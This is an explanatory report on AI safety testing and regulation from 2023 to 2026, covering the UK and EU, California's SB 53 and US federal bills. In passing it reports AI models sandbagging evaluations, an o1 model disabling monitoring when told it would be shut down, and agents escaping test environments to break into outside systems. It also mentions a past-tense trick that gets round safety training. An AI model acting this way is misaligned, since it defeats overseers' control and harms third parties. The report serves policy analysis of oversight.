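The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers identified further limits after speaking to dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit it. They can also change a model after the evaluation, and even small changes can override its safety features. A model's safety also depends on how people use it. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and for what illness, but a general-purpose model can become part of thousands of products. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, says in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate,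 says Ada Lovelace Institute* that current methods can provide useful insights but that governing AI involves more than evaluating it.

### Testing without legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main objection was that the government's testers had too little power. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the British government access to their latest models before release. By May 2024, according to press reports cited by the institute, three of the four major developers had failed to provide it. The testers could not compel them to do so, and whatever the tests found, they could not stop a release or make it conditional on further tests. The institute compared this to testing drugs to a standard set by the manufacturer, with no regulator able to refuse approval.

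As a remedy, it proposed legislation to let officials demand models, training data and documentation, and block releases that looked too dangerous. Established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and regulating AI might cost more because of the skills and computing power required, so developers might have to pay a levy.

These arguments are in some tension, because if evaluations cannot establish that a model is safe, a regulator that relies on them could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute answered that testing methods develop to suit whoever has power over the outcome. It reported that many evaluators thought current practice served companies better than the public or regulators, and argued that pre-market approval powers give regulators elsewhere the leverage to set standards. A regulator could also block a release because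 the developer had not produced enough evidence, without having to prove the model dangerous. But some authority would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and testers had not agreed on an answer in 2024.

The government answered in its founding paper for the institute that governments could develop effective rules only if they understood AI better than they did in 2023. AI companies had most of the expertise at the time, and outsiders could not verify the companies' test results. A legislature that wrote detailed requirements then might have targeted the wrong risks or made a weak test compulsory.

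This was a good argument for building expertise, but a weaker one for leaving access voluntary. A short law could have required developers to provide their models for testing without setting a standard for the results, and officials could have enforced it while they were still learning. Such a law might have made companies less cooperative in other ways, such as lending staff, or led them to release models later in Britain than elsewhere. In the founding paper, ministers did not weigh these drawbacks against the risk that developers would refuse access.

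The argument has also weakened as the institute has gained expertise. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee described the institute as an internationally recognised centre for AI testing, but found that voluntary cooperation still did not guarantee access to models before release, or action when public and company assessments differed. Companies told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the evidence showed companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their models met them.

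### The International Network

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has many leading developers, and India, which has its own institute, are not members.

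The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in time for the launch. All three tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, so they did not need special access. They measured its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a supplied text. The institutes were trying out methods to learn how to make tests in different countries comparable.

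In 2025 the members ran a larger exercise on two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. How well the safeguards worked varied with the language and the type of harm. A language model also marked the answers, and its reliability compared with human reviewers varied too, so a model that seems safer in one language may only have been marked more leniently.

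The third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The tasks involved leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because their results also depend on the tools they have and how many steps they are allowed to take. The participants focused on these problems of method rather than trying to rank the models.

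These exercises were useful, but they differed from the plan governments made at Bletchley to test new models before release. The first two covered models already available to the public, so the results could not have affected the decision to release them. National institutes did the pre-deployment testing, under their own arrangements with developers.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then, Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute described the Network's change as a new focus on the science of evaluation, meant to build trust and support the adoption of AI. A purely scientific purpose may have made it easier for the United States to remain a member, since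 President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

The members agreed at that meeting that evaluators should state what they are trying to find out, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, report uncertainty, and check their results for mistakes. They also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but did not agree on how to do it. They did not settle what information evaluators should keep secret, which tests to prioritise, or how closely everyone should follow the same report template.

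The Network answered some of these questions in 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's contents, including advice on elicitation, choosing benchmarks, keeping logs, and making settings and scoring criteria comparable. A laboratory that followed the advice would at least make clear whether its figure was for one attempt or ten. The guidance is voluntary and intended for third-party evaluators.

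Three institutes published papers on the unresolved questions. Singapore's explains how to test a whole system in realistic conditions. Canada's favours as much openness as possible, except for material such as data on biological weapons or methods that defeat safeguards. France's advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it.

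The French advice is difficult to apply to the Network as a whole, because its members have not agreed on any decision that an evaluation result would change. They have agreed on how to measure AI but, unlike the seismologists who designed a monitoring network for a future nuclear test ban, they have not said what limit, if any, the measurements would help to enforce.

### Who pays for the testing

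The Network appears to have no common budget, because neither of the UK institute's two accounts of the Network's work mentions a shared fund or set contributions from members. Britain is the coordinator for 2026, but it can only organise work that other governments are willing to fund.

The institutes' budgets differ widely. In November 2026, Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the American centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. This implies about $80 million for the UK institute, or a little over £60 million at $1.30 to the pound. By then the American body had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Opinio Juris called the British institute the only well-resourced one. The gap will probably widen, since HM Treasury's *Chancellor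 unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute.

Britain spends the most on testing, but the House of Commons committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop the majority of the most advanced models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain can pay for excellent evaluators and still depend on foreign companies and their governments for models to test. The UK institute's access to American models was interrupted in 2026.

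Members of the Network pool methods and some testing work, but not money or guaranteed access to models. They therefore pool much less than members of EMEP, Europe's acid-rain monitoring programme, who owe yearly contributions under a treaty. A government that loses interest in AI testing can stop paying for it at the next budget. Even the founding promise to fund the British institute until the end of the decade depended on the institute continuing to show that it needed the money.

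The institutes could start quickly because each government funded its own. Britain's began work as soon as ministers announced it, and no government had to wait for the others to agree on how to split the costs or to ratify a treaty. But countries with small budgets, which would benefit most from shared testing, have no right to the results of tests they cannot afford to run themselves.

### Britain's missing bill

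In July 2024 a new Labour government seemed ready to add the legal powers that Sunak had put off. Deniston, Edwards and Bond report in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* that it promised to seek "appropriate legislation" placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The King's Speech lists the government's planned laws, but a plan listed there may not lead to a bill.

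More than a year later, ministers were still preparing to consult on the AI bill. In August 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed five tests for it, including who would decide what "safe" means and what powers regulators would have to intervene, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The next King's Speech, in May 2026, covered cybersecurity, health data and digital identity but had no separate AI bill, as Jones (2026) noted for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

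Ministers have since kept open the possibility of legislation. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The government was considering whether to address reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and the rules around it. Narayan also urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no statutory power to stop them.

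The House of Commons committee wanted much more, and in November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator could demand independent checks, pause dangerous training or prohibit a release. The regulator could draw on the expertise the institute has built up since 2023, which answers the objection that no regulator has the necessary skill.

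By then the institute had become more worried. On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that it believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. He had asked it to publish its advice. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he responded by setting up a cabinet committee on AI and calling for international agreement on four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check how developers manage risk. Three years after Bletchley, he was still asking companies to be transparent, and he offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

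Testing contributed to the delay most clearly under Sunak, who cited the government's lack of understanding as a reason not to legislate and offered the institute as the alternative. But he had no bill ready, and his preference for innovation might have ruled one out anyway. The link is weaker under Labour. Ministers had promised a law, but in late 2026 they were not waiting for a particular test result, and the institute's warnings were a reason to act sooner. A respected institute may still have made it easier to go without a law, because ministers could point to its evaluations when asked what they were doing about the risks.

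The EU's experience shows only that joint testing need not stop a law already under way. The EU joined the Bletchley arrangement and later the Network, and adopted a binding AI law in 2024, but it had proposed that law in 2021, before any of the institutes existed. Joint testing may still make it easier for a government that has not started drafting to put off a law.

The House of Commons committee also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Two weeks later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common international standards before introducing a dedicated AI law. The government hopes to use its presidency of the G20 group of major economies to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. If ministers wait for that summit, they will introduce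 the bill more than three years after first promising it.

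## The dispute over how much evidence AI rules need, 2024 to 2026

Rishi Sunak argued in 2023 that governments could not write sensible AI laws before they understood the technology, but he did not say how much understanding would be enough. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report to help policymakers decide. Like the IPCC's assessments, it draws on experts from many countries, and more than 30 governments and international bodies nominate advisers. But its writers have full control of the text, so governments do not approve it line by line.

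In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence dilemma as the risk of acting either too early or too late. They warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. The dilemma arises, they argue, because the best AI systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years and evidence of harm is slow to emerge. By the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

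The evidence is also uneven. Fraud and fake sexual images are well documented, but the case that people could lose control of AI rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so people who want rules now and people who want to wait can both cite their account of the dilemma.

### Why test results mislead

Better tests should shorten the wait for evidence, but a model's results before release often fail to predict what it will do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Some tests do not measure what they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice exam, for example, a model can find the right answer through a shortcut, and its score then overstates its ability.

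A model can also score highly on a well-designed test and behave badly with real users. Researchers trained language models to sound warm and found that they became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on benchmarks as the original models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything users will try. Putting a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around some models' safety training.

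Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low. A government that bases a law on current scores may enforce the wrong limit, but waiting for more reliable scores may not remove the uncertainty.

### The case for waiting

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They warned that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks. That same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models.

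*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collected similar arguments to answer them. Newsom called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already supplies the same dangerous instructions as a model, the model adds little risk. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to calibrate against.

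These arguments are strongest against rules that limit what a model may do. Suppose a law banned any model that succeeded at a certain hacking task more than half the time. The same model could be legal or illegal depending on how many attempts the law counted. Until evaluators settle such questions, lawmakers would have to answer them more or less arbitrarily.

Lawmakers can also choose a criterion that becomes outdated. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since improved models by using more computing power when the models generate answers, so a model trained below the threshold could outperform one trained above it.

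Tests go out of date too. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that OpenAI's o3 model already outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. A law that treated expert-level performance as a distant warning sign would have been obsolete by the time it took effect.

Compliance costs are another reason for caution, especially for small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $1 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million. Different rules in each jurisdiction multiply the work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised tests could reduce these costs and that better evaluation could lead to "swifter, more confident policy decisions".

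That depends on governments acting on what they learn, as the economic models of waiting showed. The 2024 statement partly provided for this. One of its four milestones was a blueprint recommending policy responses to different conditions, which resembles a trigger. But Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them, and a blueprint would not oblige any government to act.

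### What a high standard of proof leaves out

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that researchers can study only what they can measure and what companies let them see, so a government that acts only on strong evidence will systematically neglect the other risks.

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure. A model trained not to insult a group of people may still associate that group with unflattering words.

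Past safety is weak evidence against a future disaster, especially when the record is short. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05.

Companies also employ or fund many of the people who study AI. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose. The statement later included a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note did not identify those affiliations. These ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, though they do not show that its argument is wrong.

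Biased evidence can also exaggerate a risk. Safety researchers often design experiments to provoke bad behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues caution that this behaviour may not occur in ordinary use. A lower standard of proof would justify rules against more of these exaggerated risks as well as more of the neglected dangers.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues try to resolve the dilemma by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing information.

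"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 regulatory goals. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, have an independent third party do the same, and report serious incidents. Other goals include government institutes to study AI and protection for whistleblowers. Courts could compare one developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without such rules, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down, since an engineer's warning can later become evidence against them in a lawsuit.

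The paper compares seven jurisdictions as they stood in February 2025. Counting its entries gives the following totals.

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or part | Absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
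| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, Britain and the United States had each met only one goal, setting up an institute to evaluate AI. None had required companies to give its institute anything to evaluate. The EU, which already had a binding AI law, had met the most goals. However, the totals give every goal equal weight, and they measure what governments had adopted rather than whether it worked.

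Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that their rules would burden developers, but they reply that the leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. The second is that disclosure would lead to stricter rules. They say this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

The second reply is better than the first. They give no estimate of the costs, and a promise by OpenAI or Google is little evidence of what a smaller company can afford. They also defend computing-power thresholds by arguing that a mistake would only give some companies unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

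Process rules could themselves become a way to delay. A government could collect risk reports for years without deciding what would justify a limit, and none of the 15 goals specifies what would trigger one. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a more active approach called adaptive governance. Under this approach, institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, monitor the results and revise their controls, though this still depends on someone being willing to make the revisions.

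### How far AI resembles tobacco

Casper and colleagues argue that industries used demands for more evidence to delay action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the first American regulation came in 1966 and required only a brief warning on cigarette packets. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty.

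AI companies could similarly hide what they know, because they hold the training data and internal test results, and some have more capable models than they have released. The California report cites a 2024 index of disclosure in which major developers averaged 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for the effects of their models on society. AI companies also pay for much of the research in their field, as tobacco companies did.

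By 1964, when the US Surgeon General formally blamed smoking for lung cancer, the harm was already visible in death rates, whereas experts still disagree about whether the worst AI risks are decades away or will ever arrive. AI companies have also published some of the most worrying evidence themselves. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Publishing a warning doesn't prove that a company has disclosed everything, but it is very different from the tobacco industry's campaign of denial. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* also describes AI companies as divided over California's later bill, with Anthropic an early supporter.

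Other differences from tobacco make AI harder to deal with. Nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole, whereas a smoker can quit. People can also use an AI model almost anywhere, while a country can regulate cigarettes within its borders fairly well, despite some smuggling.

Fossil fuels are a closer match because they are very useful and scientists had to predict much of the damage before anyone could observe it. Bommasani and colleagues report that researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. An outside assessment could have exposed the contradiction much earlier.

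The four historical examples are limited as evidence because the danger turned out to be real in all of them. A fair test would also include cases where people called for more research and the feared harm turned out to be small. Some of the early 1980s predictions about Germany's forests would qualify. The history gives outsiders good reason to demand access to companies' evidence, but they cannot predict from it what they will find.

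### From the veto to SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three academics to recommend how California should govern AI. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had signed the 2024 statement. Their working group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report that June. The report did not support or oppose any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless argued in the report that governments need not wait for observed harm. They also counted historical comparisons, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, and noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause extensive harm. They cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o1 model, when told that its actions were being monitored and that it would be shut down, tried to disable the monitoring 5 per cent of the time. They saw such results as a reason for outside scrutiny, though they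 did not think the results showed an immediate danger.

They also answered the argument that early rules lock in mistakes by pointing out that waiting can do the same. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community, and its weak security outlasted that community. In 1988 a student's program spread to between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses years before, but by then the design was hard to change.

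The report kept some of the case for waiting, advising policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but its practical recommendations were close to those of Casper and colleagues. In July 2025 all 17 signatories of the 2024 statement and three people who had worked on the California report published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025). They argued that policy must help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that governments should respond to disagreement among experts by speeding up the research. The signatories had also asked for more transparency in 2024, so this was more a change of emphasis than a reversal.

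The state's next bill, SB 53, was written to implement the report's recommendations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares the report's main recommendations with SB 53's duties, as listed in the Legislature's summary and by the law firm ZwillGen (2025).

| Recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year |
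| Disclose risks and test results | They must publish transparency reports and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state |
| Report harmful incidents | They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees who report safety violations gain legal protection |
| Support independent evaluation | Not among the listed duties |
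| Disclose where training data came from | Not among the listed duties, though a separate 2024 law covers some of this |

SB 53 is binding, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations (Morrison Foerster, 2025) of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). That is small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a model. The law also overrides local rules on catastrophic AI risk adopted since the start of 2025, so cities cannot require more (Plural Policy, 2025).

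SB 53's most important omission is independent evaluation, because the report's motto was "trust but verify". The report used the history of the tobacco and oil industries to argue that disclosure is not enough when a company chooses what to disclose. SB 53 gives the public much more to read, but developers write most of it. The law also covers developers based on how much computing power they use, although the report had warned that such thresholds need regular revision.

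In California, seeking more evidence both delayed regulation and helped make it possible. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly for lack of evidence, and commissioned a study. The law that followed came a year later and was, according to the California Assembly's analysis, "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 1047 had also been intended to make safety practices more transparent, and it is hard to see what evidence the state gained on that part by waiting. But the study led to a bill Newsom was willing to sign, and without the study he might have vetoed another one.

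The state panel built directly on the first edition of the international report, published in January 2025, though the panel was not a shared programme. Less than two years after governments jointly commissioned the report at Bletchley, it had contributed to a binding law, SB 53. It contributed mainly by documenting how much was unknown, which supported a law requiring disclosure. SB 53 sets no limits based on findings about what models can do.

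The law probably changed companies' behaviour only modestly at first. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when this was still largely voluntary. Events outside the panel may also have helped the bill. Between the draft and final reports, new models provided more evidence that AI could help novices with biological weapons, and Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

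### Who brings evidence to regulators

US federal agencies often invite written comments before they make rules. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. If companies dominate regulation in this way, one might expect to see signs of it in what they send to regulators.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations on AI. They collected 13,698 comments and removed duplicates, supplementary material and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations from each comment. In a check against hand-labelled documents, about one in five of the citations it extracted did not match. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government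 documents and websites, and the commenters into six groups.

Businesses cited less evidence than every other group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Government bodies and trade associations also cited more than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to the groups that represent them.

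Over half of the commenters, including some of every kind, cited their own work at least once, but just 38 organisations, including universities, civil society groups and companies, made 55 per cent of these self-citations. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed. That is a high share for evidence meant to inform regulation, but requiring peer review would exclude much of the newest work on AI.

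Tran and colleagues see a conflict between businesses' calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic, and how little businesses cite. Their data cannot establish this, because they did not record what each comment asked the government to do. The companies that cited least may not be the ones that called for more evidence. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical information, since a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and a cited website may contain a detailed technical report. The study also does not cover lobbying, testimony to Congress or private meetings, through which companies may have much more influence than through written comments.

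## From voluntary to mandatory AI testing, 2024 to 2026

The European Union wrote its rules for frontier AI before it had much ability to test the models itself. It adopted the AI Act in 2024 and built up most of its evaluation staff and scientific advice afterwards. The United States started with testing. By December 2026, federal officials were reviewing new models with the developers' consent, while Congress was still debating whether to make testing compulsory.

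### The European Union legislates first

The European Commission drafted the AI Act around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, before chatbots became popular. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, the EU later "scrambled to modify" the text to cover generative models, while OpenAI was itself asking governments to license the most powerful ones.

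The final law sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and the Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

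The developer is therefore the first tester, and the Commission can check its work. It starts by asking for documents. If these do not settle whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface, or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

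A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, it can issue a "qualified alert". The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but the alert does not oblige it to act.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had had these enforcement powers for four months, and an investigation that begins with a request for documents can take longer than that. It is too early to know whether the Commission would restrict a popular model because of a test result.

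Even so, the European law weakens the British argument of 2023 that governments had to understand AI before they could regulate it. The EU gave itself a right to test models before it knew what the tests would find. Legislating early had drawbacks, though. The EU had to rewrite its text during the negotiations, and it selected models by the computing power used to train them because it had no agreed measure of how dangerous they were.

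### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered onerous. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order also told agencies to consider withholding some federal funding from states with such laws. The administration said the country needed a single national framework to keep up with China.

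The discussion changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. That month, the UK AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model, including a 32-step attack to take over a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

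Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The simulated network also had no defenders responding to the attack, so the test did not measure how the model would do against a well-protected company. But the result showed that the model could carry out a long attack by itself, and it came from a government laboratory rather than the company selling the model.

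In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after the Mythos announcement. He finds it most noticeable among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. It is hard to say how much of this the British tests caused, since Anthropic had already announced what the model could do. The tests probably made it harder to dismiss the announcement as marketing.

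The administration responded with more testing. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order under which developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to new frontier models for up to 30 days. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so the agencies can look for problems but have no new power to stop a release.

### Incidents, an accord and a deadline for auditors

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had got out of their test environment and into another company's systems, and other disclosures followed. By November, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), California was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

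In these incidents, agents broke into real systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Critics therefore could not dismiss the incidents, as they can laboratory results, by saying that the network was artificial or that the evaluators had provoked the model. The incidents also exposed a risk in testing itself, since evaluators need to give agents realistic tools and tasks, and some agents had used the tools outside the test.

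The first official reaction to the OpenAI incident disappointed people who wanted rules. A columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times piece *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) that most people were treating the incident as a mistake to learn from that required no new laws.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. The Associated Press reported that he presented it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, replied on 8 October that self-policing was not enough. He argued that voluntary restraint is hard to sustain because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its competitors, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff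 Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new body that oversees AI policy, then gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes the accord more specific, but it appears to rest on the accord's voluntary commitments, so a company that ignored it might anger the president without breaking any law.

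Hiring an auditor also doesn't settle what happens after the audit. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. A bank's auditor can refuse to approve the accounts, and a regulator can act on the refusal. The AI accord provides for an auditor but not for a regulator to act on the audit.

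### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Congress had started work on a mandatory system before the summer incidents. On 4 June, two days after Trump's order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined voluntary and compulsory testing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists a federal voluntary testing programme among the draft's provisions. The draft would also have given CAISI, the American testing centre, a statutory basis.

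Under the compulsory part, CAISI would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's maximum. NetChoice, a technology industry group, still objected that the audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets.

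The draft's treatment of state law caused more trouble. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

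As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package. He called the process "frustratingly slow".

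The July bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and would have let the government suspend a dangerous model's development or deployment. According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill, the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but left states free to regulate most uses of AI.

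Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version would override only state laws less strict than the federal rules, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It would also require more incident reports, and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

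### Three bills in December 2026

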